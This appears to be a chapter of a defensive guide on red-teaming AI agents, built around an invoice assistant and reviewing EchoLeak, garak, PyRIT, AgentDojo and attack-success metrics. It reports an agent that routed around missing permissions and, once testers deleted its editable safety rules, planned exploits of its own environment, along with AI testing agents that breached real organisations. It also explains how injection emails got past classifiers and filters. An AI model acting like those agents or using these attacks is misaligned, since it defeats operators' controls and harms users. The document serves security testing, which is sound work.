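A red team can reach its goal by one route and leave most of the application untested. OWASP divides agents into four layers for penetration testing, and a red team can use the same layers to state which parts it tested. The last column shows what the invoice assistant's testers might report.

| Layer | What testers try | At the invoice assistant | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
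| Model reasoning | Give the agent a different goal or mislead its reasoning | Emails that try to add a task | Text of emails tested; scanned attachments not tested |
| Tool execution | Cause forbidden calls, or alter the values in permitted ones | Changes to the register, payments, replies | Register and payments tested; replies not tested |
| Infrastructure | Exploit logins, keys, servers and logs | The assistant's account and its logs | Logs tested; the rest not tested |
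| Communication between agents | Forge messages or pose as another agent | Replies that a supplier's own AI agent may read | Not tested |

Testers who focus on the model tend to neglect infrastructure. Microsoft's red team found an outdated video component in an application that used AI to process videos. An attacker who uploaded a malicious file might have reached internal resources and gained further privileges. The developers fixed the weakness, which was unrelated to the model, by updating the component and isolating it from the network. Also at the infrastructure layer, OWASP wants testers to check that a manipulated agent can't suppress or change its own logs, because investigators would rely on them.

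The bottom row can be relevant even to an application with a single agent. The assistant writes to suppliers, and some of them may have agents that read its emails, so an injection could pass from one company to the other.

OWASP tells testers to set minimum coverage in advance, including how many attacks they will run in each layer, and to treat any gap in coverage as a finding. Testers should list these gaps separately from confirmed weaknesses. If scanned attachments went untested and the report didn't say so, a reader could take the absence of findings about them as a sign that they are safe.

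Human oversight is hard to assign to one layer. OWASP suggests testing whether urgent wording, confusing details or a large number of requests can get an approver to agree to something they would normally reject. For example, the testers could send the invoice assistant's approver thirty harmless payments to approve late on a Friday, followed by a bad one. The authorisation should explicitly cover this exercise because it tests a person.

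### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a chain of weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and files. An outsider could email an employee, and when the employee later asked Copilot about something internal, confidential data could leave the company without the employee clicking on anything. The researchers named the attack EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft.

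Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the chain from public material. It got past three safeguards.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injection classifier | Detect instructions to Copilot in incoming text | Probabilistic |
| Link filter | Remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers | Deterministic |
| Content security policy | Let the browser load content only from permitted addresses | Deterministic |

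Two of the three safeguards were deterministic, and the attack passed them because the filter didn't recognise every form of link and the list of permitted addresses was too broad. Testers who checked each safeguard only against the cases its developers had in mind could have approved all three.

Microsoft began working on corrections in the spring and completed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes some links and images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added ways to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. The two researchers did not reproduce the attack, and some of their conclusions about Microsoft's filters are inferences.

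Microsoft rated the weakness 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacker who had used the weakness against customers.

### An agent that helped its testers

The Mondaq article describes an assessment of a consumer assistant that handles everyday personal and business tasks. The testers used only the chat window, as any customer could. They gained complete and lasting control of the environment the assistant ran in, mostly by asking it to help.

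The agent could run arbitrary commands. When it lacked a permission or couldn't reach the outside network, it tried other ways until one worked, because its developers had configured it to be resourceful and act without asking. Its safety rules were in an ordinary text file that its account could edit. After the testers deleted the rules, the agent searched its surroundings for weaknesses and wrote a plan for exploiting them. The testers didn't carry out the plan, because the fact that the agent would write it was already a finding. They also had the agent write a message with a hidden injection meant to take over another user's agent.

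The firm repeatedly sees the same failures: safety rules that exist only in a prompt, tools broader than the product needs, exposed passwords and keys, and accounts with too many permissions. These overlap considerably with those NVIDIA's red team kept finding. However, the firm is describing work it sells to clients, and the article doesn't identify the product, so readers can't check the claims.

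The invoice assistant's register has a similar flaw to the text file with the safety rules. In both cases, the agent can edit the information that is supposed to restrict it.

### Human testers, scanners, frameworks and AI agents

Testers can work by hand or use programs that automate part of the work.

| Tester | Takes in | Finds | Tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | A goal and any documentation | Unexpected combinations of functions, and harms that require judgement | Rare failures and variants that there is no time to try |
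| Scanner, such as garak | A connection to a model or chatbot | Known kinds of attack that work on it | Attacks specific to the application, and effects outside its answers |
| Framework, such as PyRIT | A target, an objective and a choice of attack methods | Many variants of an attack that a person has planned | Objectives and routes that nobody planned |
| AI agent | A goal, access to the target and feedback on each attempt | Wordings and strategies suited to the target | Harms that its measure of success leaves out |

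Garak is an open-source scanner maintained by NVIDIA. Its "probes" send attacks to the target, its "detectors" check the replies for signs of success, and it produces a report at the end. A team can run it with little preparation and repeat it whenever the model changes. But a detector that reads only the assistant's reply can't show whether the register has changed.

PyRIT is Microsoft's open-source framework for building such tests. It supplies collections of prompts, converters that rewrite or encode them, automated attack strategies that adapt to the target's answers, and tools that score the results. A person still has to set the objective and connect the parts. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit PyRIT with moving their team from fully manual testing to testing supported by automation. It lets them repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely it is to work. They write that a language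 model can score simple cases, such as hate speech, but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine or cybersecurity.

According to OWASP's 2024 comparison, both tools test for direct prompt injection, but neither tests for indirect injection, which is how an attacker would reach the invoice assistant. Current versions may differ, so a team should check what they offer. Either way, the testers would have to write their own check for a payment to the wrong account.

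#### Evidence on humans and machines

Some studies favour human testers and others favour automation, partly because they count success differently. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants and tested a search program, in which a language model kept revising earlier attacks, on 29 of the same scenarios. Each scenario had a model, a defence and a harmful action to cause. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent of them with up to 800 queries each. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the program.

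The comparison with the whole group is somewhat unfair because many people attempted each scenario independently, while the program had only one run. The researchers expect that several runs would have improved its result considerably.

Averaging over all human attempts can make human attackers look much weaker than automated ones. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) introduces PIMiner, an AI agent that learns attack strategies. On one benchmark, PIMiner succeeded on its first try in 28.6 per cent of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the paper contrasts this with an average of 1.0 per cent for human attackers. Nasr and colleagues warn against such averages because beginners and people who submit the same attack repeatedly may account for most entries in an open competition. A company hiring a red team would want to know what skilled testers achieve.

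Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attack attempts on a training platform run by their employer, Dreadnode. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked only by hand. One program failed 613 times before it succeeded, and few people would have had the patience to try that often by hand. Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones, but the researchers note that users rarely write a program for a problem they can solve in minutes. Users who write programs are probably also more skilled or more persistent, so the difference in success can't be attributed to automation alone.

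In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that their own automated search found 47 weaknesses in the model GPT-OSS-20B, while human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. They tested the model alone, not an application built on it.

In all four studies, the researchers decided in advance what would count as success, so the studies measure how well humans and machines find an attack for a given purpose. They provide little evidence about who would think of the register. Once somebody has thought of it, a program can try thousands of emails. Newer AI agents may also discover such routes themselves. The consumer assistant that planned attacks on its own surroundings is a sign that they can, but these studies didn't test it.

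Automated testers can also produce many variations of one attack. *AutoPI* (2026) observes that most testers aim to succeed within a limited number of attempts, and proposes a method that looks for substantially different attacks instead. Finding three different ways to trigger a payment is more useful to developers than finding three hundred wordings of the same attack email.

Human testing is expensive, though perhaps less so than people assume. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven experts spent 144 hours attacking AI agents at a cost of about 20,000 dollars. Of the 2,894 attacks they submitted, 386 worked on at least one model, so each successful attack cost about 52 dollars. Testing an unfamiliar application would cost more per finding because the testers would first have to learn how it works.

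Srivastava and colleagues conclude that automation and human oversight should be used together. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and also raises a concern about how automation affects red teamers' chances to develop their skills. For the invoice assistant, people could sensibly study the tools and permissions and choose the attack routes, while programs vary the emails and repeat the attempts.

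### Reviewing the test environment

An exploit test is an attempt to cause harm, so testers need to be sure any harm stays inside the test environment. The invoice assistant's test copy has a payment service that moves no real money, invented invoices, and a mail server that stores every message instead of delivering it. If a developer copied the production configuration and forgot to replace the email credentials, a successful attack could send real suppliers each other's prices.

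A red team that uses AI agents risks having them break into real organisations. This happened in 2026 during tests of models' hacking abilities. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured evaluations, and OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face.

The test environment needs its own design review before the first attack. The reviewers ask which addresses the machines can reach, whose credentials they hold and who can stop the test at any hour. If an AI agent does the testing, they should assume it will try everything its permissions allow. An instruction to stay within scope is a probabilistic safeguard, so ordinary code should also block every connection the test doesn't need.

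Isolation makes the test less realistic. For example, a test copy with no outside connections can't leak data through a permitted outside service. The team can build a harmless imitation of that service inside the test network, or test the real one separately with its owner's permission. After testing, somebody has to undo changes to the register, clear the assistant's memory and delete any passwords the testers collected.

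### Red teaming as security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed recent cases of AI red teaming and the research literature. They found it unclear what AI red teaming consists of and what role it could play in regulation. They accept that it may be valuable and that companies may do it well in private. But they argue that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk comes close to security theatre, which means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

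A company can announce that experts have red-teamed its product without revealing what the testers tried to achieve, how long they had or which parts they were allowed to test. A test with weak attackers and a narrow scope will produce few findings, which makes the product look secure. The testers may also depend on the company for their next contract.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the scepticism about red teaming and argue that no technical measure, including red teaming, can guarantee that a system is secure. They aim to raise the cost of an attack, ideally above what the attacker would gain, through repeated rounds of testing and correction. They also distinguish red teaming from running a fixed benchmark, because testers can look for harms that no benchmark includes yet.

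This is a good defence of red teaming as a way to find weaknesses, but not of the announcements that Feffer and colleagues criticise. Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018, but outside researchers found EchoLeak. That doesn't make the team's work worthless, but customers would have been wrong to take its existence as proof that Copilot was safe.

Feffer and colleagues propose a bank of questions to guide future red teaming, and the answers would let readers judge a report for themselves. For example, the invoice assistant's testers could write that they sent 40 emails from an outside account, that 6 of them redirected a payment of 900 euros, and that they did not test scanned attachments or replies to suppliers. A manager could learn from this what to fix and what to test next, but could not learn either from the words "independently red-teamed" alone.

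## Measuring attack success

The invoice assistant's red team sent 40 emails, and 6 of them redirected a payment, so the attack success rate (successful attempts as a share of all attempts) was 15 per cent. The testers could also exclude the 25 emails that the classifier flagged and report a rate of 40 per cent, or 6 of the remaining 15. Both figures are correct, but the first covers the whole application and the second covers only emails that got past the classifier.

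*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) calls the attack success rate a primary measure of red teaming, but notes that its definition varies between studies. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of system safety or attack strength are invalid because the rates being compared measure different things, or poorly measure what they are supposed to.

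### Attempts, attacks, attackers and tasks

Suppose four testers each write five emails meant to redirect a payment, and send each one to ten fresh copies of the assistant. One email works six times, two others work once each, and the other 17 never work. Two of the testers wrote the three successful emails.

| What the testers count | Successes | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts (every email sent) | 8 of 200 | 4% |
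| Attacks (emails that worked at least once) | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Attackers (testers who succeeded at least once) | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Tasks (harmful goals that somebody achieved) | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The rates per attacker and per task help a company judge whether a determined person could steal a payment, while the rate per attempt is more useful for comparing two versions of the assistant under the same attacks. None of these rates measures how varied the successful attacks were. Six of the eight successes came from a single email, so fixing one weakness might remove most of them.

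The choice of denominator also makes a large difference in real tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions.

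Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in the competition. Attacks on it succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts, but participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35 per cent). Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least resistant, with attacks succeeding in 8.5 per cent of attempts and at least once in every scenario. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus when measured by attempts, but less than three times as vulnerable when measured by scenarios.

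### What counts as success

A pass criterion determines whether a test run passes. For T1, the team could fail the assistant when the model requests a forbidden change, when the register changes, or when the money reaches the attacker's account. Choosing a later event gives a lower attack success rate because other safeguards may stop the attack first. The team needs to use the earliest event to test S2 alone and the last to test the whole application.

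For most attacks, Dziemian and colleagues counted a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of cases, nearly twice the published attack success rate of 8.5 per cent. Concealment matters because a victim who notices a theft at once may be able to stop the payment. But a company that wants to know how often a model follows an attacker's instructions needs the higher figure.

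The criterion must also specify how reliably an attack has to work. If the four testers counted only emails that worked in more than half of their ten attempts, they would report 1 of 20 instead of 3 of 20. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks against the same models, many failed.

An average over different harms can hide the most important one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, tested an agent on five harmful tasks. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger. The worst was emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* gives an average success rate of 57 per cent, but the agent carried out some tasks far more often than others. The team with the invoice assistant should therefore report T1, T2 and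 T3 separately.

### Errors by automated judges

Testers use automated judges because they can't read thousands of test runs themselves. Ordinary code can check whether a payment went to the wrong account, but testers often use a language model to check whether a reply reveals a supplier's prices in different words, because code can't easily do that.

Most scenarios in the competition used both kinds of judge. Code compared the agent's tool calls with the harmful action, and a language model scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. An attack had to score above 7 on each. The organisers chose this threshold from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data, so another equally reasonable threshold could have changed the published rates.

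Judge errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts truly succeed, and the judge recognises 90 per cent of successes but also mistakes 2 per cent of failures for successes. It will report about 9 real successes and 20 false ones. The reported rate is then 2.9 per cent, almost three times the true rate of 1 per cent. The general relationship is:

```
reported rate = true rate × share of successes recognised
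              + (1 − true rate) × share of failures misjudged
```

The team can estimate both shares by having people label a sample of runs, including some that the judge called failures, and then solve the equation for the true rate. But this correction is unreliable when the rates are low. If the judge could be misjudging anywhere from 1 to 3 per cent of failures, a reported rate of 2.9 per cent could mean a true rate of anywhere from 0 to about 2 per cent. Checking the payment service's records with code avoids most of this problem.

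Programs that search for attacks can make judge errors worse, because they favour anything that raises their score. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their attacking programs had learned to score well by repeating text, which revealed nothing useful about the defence, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. In their online competition, even the automatic check of the agent's actions was sometimes wrong, and human judges decided participants' appeals.

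### False alarms and completed tasks

A safeguard can stop attacks by blocking nearly everything, so testers need to report how many harmless inputs it blocks and how many legitimate tasks the application still completes.

Nasr and colleagues measured both security and usefulness on the same benchmark. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 per cent of legitimate tasks without a defence, but only 39 per cent with either of two injection classifiers, Protect AI's detector or PIGuard. A report that gave only the lower attack success rates would omit that the agent lost almost half its usefulness.

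Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem because most emails are harmless. Suppose the invoice assistant receives 2,000 emails a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. If S1 flags 1 per cent of harmless emails and 90 per cent of malicious ones, it raises about 20 false alarms a day and catches one attack every five or six days. An employee who reviews the flagged emails would see about 110 false alarms for each malicious email, and might stop reading them carefully.

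Testers should also measure how many legitimate tasks the application completes while it is under attack. If the assistant stops work whenever it finds an injection, it protects the money, but anyone with an email account can delay the company's payments by sending one.

### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich, measures security and usefulness together. It has four simulated environments: Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking. Each contains invented data and tools that an agent can use.

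Each attack scenario combines a legitimate user task with a harmful injection task. For example, the user might ask the agent to find a date for a meeting, while the data contains a planted instruction to email a stranger. The agent receives this instruction through one of its tool calls and then continues working. Afterwards, the benchmark automatically checks whether the agent completed each task, which gives four possible outcomes.

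| | Injection task completed | Injection task not completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User task completed | The attack worked, and the user may notice nothing | The agent worked as intended |
| User task not completed | The attack worked, but the missing result may alert the user | The attack failed, but the user's work did not get done |

Testers have to decide whether the bottom-left outcome counts as a success for the attacker. Nasr and colleagues counted it in their main results, but participants in their competition scored only if the agent completed both tasks.

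The team with the invoice assistant could build its own scenarios in the same way. The user task might be to pay a genuine invoice, and the injection task might be to replace the supplier's account number. Code would then compare the register and the payment records with their expected contents.

CAISI's staff spent several days fixing errors in AgentDojo's scenarios and extending it. They added tasks in which malicious instructions direct the agent to download and run an untrusted program, send out large amounts of a user's data, or email personalised phishing messages to everyone the user is meeting. The agent often followed these instructions too.

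AgentDojo is still in use, and Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* offers it as a ready-made test, based on a version that the US institute extended. Its environments are still useful for trying out new attacks, but a strong model's perfect score against the original attacks is poor evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, while their own attacks succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) described commonly used robustness evaluations in general as saturated by the company's latest models, meaning that the models do so well that scores can no longer show improvement.

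### Sampling error

A limited number of runs gives only an estimate of the true success rate. Suppose the testers attack the assistant 100 times and never succeed. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − p)^100. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the testers can therefore rule out rates above about 3 per cent, but not a rate of 2 per cent. As a rule of thumb, when no attack succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate at this confidence level is 3 divided by the number of runs.

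Comparing two versions takes even more runs. Suppose attacks succeed in 10 of 200 runs before a change to the prompt rule and in 4 of 200 afterwards. The rate seems to have fallen by more than half, from 5 to 2 per cent. The approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference is:

```
standard error = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 200)
               ≈ 1.83 percentage points
interval       = 3 ± 1.96 × 1.83
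               ≈ −0.6 to 6.6 percentage points
```

The interval includes zero, so the results don't clearly show whether the change helped. The team would need nearly 600 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall from 5 to 2 per cent.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but ten runs of the same email are less informative than one run each of ten different emails. In the example with four testers, one unusually good email produced most of the successes. Without it, the rate per attempt might have been 1 per cent instead of 4. The team could allow for this by treating each email, not each run, as one observation. More runs reduce only the error due to chance, so a thousand runs of unrealistic attacks still give a misleading rate.

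### Repeated attempts

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1 per cent chance per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula overestimates the risk when some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never work in half of the scenarios and work 2 per cent of the time in the other half. The average success rate is still 1 per cent, but after 100 attempts at each scenario the attacker has succeeded in about 43 per cent of them, compared with the formula's estimate of 63 per cent.

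CAISI's results suggest that the chance of success differs between tasks. The average success rate across five harmful tasks rose from 57 per cent with one attempt at each to 80 per cent with 25. If every task had had a 57 per cent chance per attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25 attempts.

Model developers have begun to publish attack success rates by number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The news site VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (the document on testing and safety that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July card for Claude Opus 5. The last column below is calculated with the formula for independent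 attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Expected if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

In every row, repeated attempts helped the attacker a great deal, but less than the formula predicts. A company therefore can't reliably calculate the success rate for a hundred attempts from the rate for one, and has to measure it.

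The formula can also underestimate the risk, because real attackers learn from their failures. If they improve the email after each attempt, later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, successes against each model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants had not run out of working attacks when the competition ended.

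### Static and adaptive evaluation

A static test set is a list of attacks that testers don't change to suit the safeguard. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the safeguard. Static sets take few resources to run and are easy to repeat, but developers may tune a safeguard to the attacks on the list without making it resistant to new ones.

CAISI compared the two approaches on an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack in AgentDojo succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random sample of the user tasks in the Workspace environment. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time on Workspace tasks they had set aside. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may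 not need to know much about the application. The model is now old, but a static test would miss the same kind of weakness in a new one.

#### "The Attacker Moves Second"

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published a larger study of how researchers evaluate defences. They tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, whereas most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

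On AgentDojo, they used the same search program that they compared with human attackers, again with up to 800 queries per scenario. The table shows results for agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the adaptive rates for GPT-5 Mini in the last column.

| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
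| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Spotlighting, which marks outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text, are prompt-based defences. Reported success rates against them were as low as 1 per cent for static attacks and above 95 per cent for adaptive attacks. The 1 per cent rate was for Spotlighting combined with a model trained to resist injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static rate only from 30 to 28 per cent, so most of the apparent protection in the 1 per cent result probably came from the model.

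GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the headline result. Adaptive attacks against it succeeded in 47 per cent of scenarios with Spotlighting and 69 per cent with Prompt Sandwiching. The researchers believe a larger budget would have raised these rates, but they didn't test this. Static attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without the defences in the table, so all of those defences would have received the same perfect score in a static test.

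The study reports results only for single defences and for defences combined with the specially trained model. The researchers write that their attacks also got past combinations of classifiers, but their table gives no success rates for these. They left out designs such as CaMeL, whose fixed plans would have made most of their attacks fail automatically. An application with S3 and S6 could therefore resist attacks much better than the table suggests.

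The attackers also had generous resources. When they attacked a classifier, their program received the classifier's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. Someone who emails the invoice assistant would see only a reply, or nothing.

Finally, the researchers warn against comparing rates across defences, because they followed each defence's original evaluation and used different benchmarks and attacks. Even for one defence, the rate depends on the model and the attacker. In the table, attacks on PIGuard succeeded in 71 per cent of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49 per cent with GPT-5 Mini. Ma and colleagues, who used a different adaptive attack and GPT-4o-mini, measured 28 per cent. Any quoted attack success rate for PIGuard should therefore name the model and the attack.

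### Comparing published rates

Rates in system cards present the same difficulty. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded in coding tasks. A later VentureBeat article reports that an adaptive attacking tool from Gray Swan succeeded in 7.03 per cent of single attempts against Opus 4.8, a newer model. Readers can't tell from these two rates alone whether the newer model is easier to manipulate in coding tasks or the attacks have become stronger.

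Safeguards outside the model also affect the rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, apparently with Anthropic's safeguards switched on. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 gives a rate of 3.70 per cent, down from 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, for what seems to be the same test without safeguards. A company building its own application on the model may not have those safeguards, so the 3.70 per cent figure is more relevant to it. Even zero successes in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true rate of about 2 per cent, if the scenarios were a random sample.

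Independent measurements are valuable because developers have an interest in good results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for many companies' models and keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that injections succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A gap this wide on the same test is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0 per cent in July, but Gray Swan may have changed the attacks since then, so this doesn't show that Opus 5 is more resistant than Argon.

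To make a fair comparison, testers have to keep everything the same except what they are comparing. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes an adaptive method that isolates one variable at a time. If the invoice assistant's developers want to compare two models, they should use the same tasks, tools, safeguards, judge and number of attempts for both. The attacker should also get the same chance to adapt to each model, because reusing attacks written for the first model would favour the second.

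### How strong an attacker to assume

Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation should consider the strongest possible attacker, who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power. They do not consider a defence secure if it fails after a day of computing on rented machines. They also point out that experiments can show only that a serious effort to break a defence failed, not that the defence is robust.

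One argument for this standard is that once somebody finds a wording that works, others can copy it. Dziemian and colleagues reran the few attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 on other models, and between 44 and 81 per cent succeeded, depending on the model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on less resistant models were much less likely to work on more resistant ones. Strong attacks can also take few queries to find. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, Nasr and colleagues' program needed a median of 14 queries in the scenarios where it succeeded.

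On the other hand, a company has to decide how to spend its budget, and most attackers are not the strongest possible. Nasr and colleagues accept that classifiers can be useful against unsophisticated attacks, even though they don't stop determined ones. Success rates also depend on what attackers can see and know. Participants in the competition analysed by Dziemian and colleagues could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which tool call to aim for. The researchers therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

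The attacker's access also depends on how the company reacts to failed attempts. In the red team's test, 15 per cent of emails succeeded, 62.5 per cent triggered the classifier and the rest had no effect. If these chances stayed the same and nobody reacted to the alarms, an attacker could continue until an email worked. If the company blocked the attacker after the first alarm, the chance of success would be about 19 per cent (0.15 divided by 0.775). Blocking an email address would not be enough, because the attacker can easily get another. The company would have to recognise the new emails as part of the same attack, or stop the assistant from editing bank details until someone had investigated.

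Competitions are not a perfect substitute for the strongest attacker either, because prizes influence who takes part and how hard they try. Nasr and colleagues offered 20,000 dollars, and the competition studied by Dziemian and colleagues offered 40,000. Gray Swan's new contest offers 300,000 dollars (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A criminal who could redirect a large company's payments might earn more than that from one successful attack.

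The right standard depends on the claim. If the company claims that S3 refuses every payment to an unregistered account, one success by any attacker refutes it, however much effort the attack took. For S1, the company needs to know how the success rate changes with the number of attempts and with what the attacker can see. For T1, the testers should assume a strong attacker in both cases, because a stolen payment is worth a lot of effort and the emails cost almost nothing to send. For T3, they can reasonably start with an ordinary employee who has a normal account and no special tools.

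## From findings to fixes and regression tests

The red team's emails led the invoice assistant to replace a supplier's bank account in the register. The company must now fix this weakness and write regression tests for it. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends using red teaming as a continuous source of such tests. Testers look for attacks that succeed, then add some of them to the test suite as reproducible cases. Zhou developed the framework from published research and work on an assistant for a clinical research platform, and acknowledges that it still needs empirical evaluation in several organisations.

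### Reproducing the finding

Six of the red team's 40 emails worked. The team picks one of them and tests it 50 times, each time restoring the test copy to its original state, sending the email and checking the register. If the bank account changes in 10 of the 50 runs, this email reproduces the weakness 20 per cent of the time. The red team's rate of 15 per cent is an average across all 40 emails, so it would be the wrong figure for planning a test with this one.

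The team records the rate together with the exact configuration:

- the model version and its sampling settings;
- the prompt template and the tool descriptions;
- the permissions of the assistant's account;
- the version and settings of S1, the classifier;
- the contents of the register and of the assistant's memory;
- the email as it arrived, with its attachments.

To reproduce a failure despite the model's randomness, developers have to control, replay or at least log the random parts of a run. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), current testing frameworks offer little help with this. The team therefore keeps the complete log of one successful run, so it can replay the model's request to the register tool without running the model. In the uncorrected version, the replayed request changes the account every time.

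Zhang and colleagues also recommend recording where outside text appears in the prompt, because models are more likely to follow instructions near the end. If developers later moved the email elsewhere in the prompt, the success rate could change even with the same email and model.

### Finding the cause and choosing the layer

The log shows that S1 missed the email, the model requested the change, the tool code passed the request on, and the register service accepted it because the assistant's account had permission. The company could intervene at several of these steps.

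| Layer | Possible correction | What would still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier (S1) | Train it to recognise the six emails | It could miss a new wording |
| Prompt (S2) | Forbid changes to bank details because of an email | The model might not obey |
| Model | Switch to a more resistant one | A few emails would still work |
| Tool | Remove the assistant's access to the register | Employees would have to enter every change themselves |
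| Register service | Hold each change until a person has verified it | Someone could deceive that person |

The company fixes the register service. When the assistant requests a change to a supplier's bank details, the service stores it as unverified, and the payment service keeps using the old account. A clerk in accounting phones the supplier and confirms the change in a program that the assistant can't access.

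The clerk must call the phone number in the signed contract, not the one in the register. The red team had already persuaded the assistant to change a phone number in the register, so an attacker could do the same and then answer the clerk's call. The service also holds changes to phone numbers and email addresses.

The team then checks whether other safeguards make the same mistake of relying on data that the assistant can edit. S6, the list of permitted recipients, is safe because only an administrator can change it. It would stop being safe if somebody set it to copy suppliers' addresses from the register automatically.

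Companies that train their own models can also fix flaws in the models themselves. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its automated red team had found a new class of prompt injections against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, and that it had responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes one of the attacks, in which a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only wanted an out-of-office reply.

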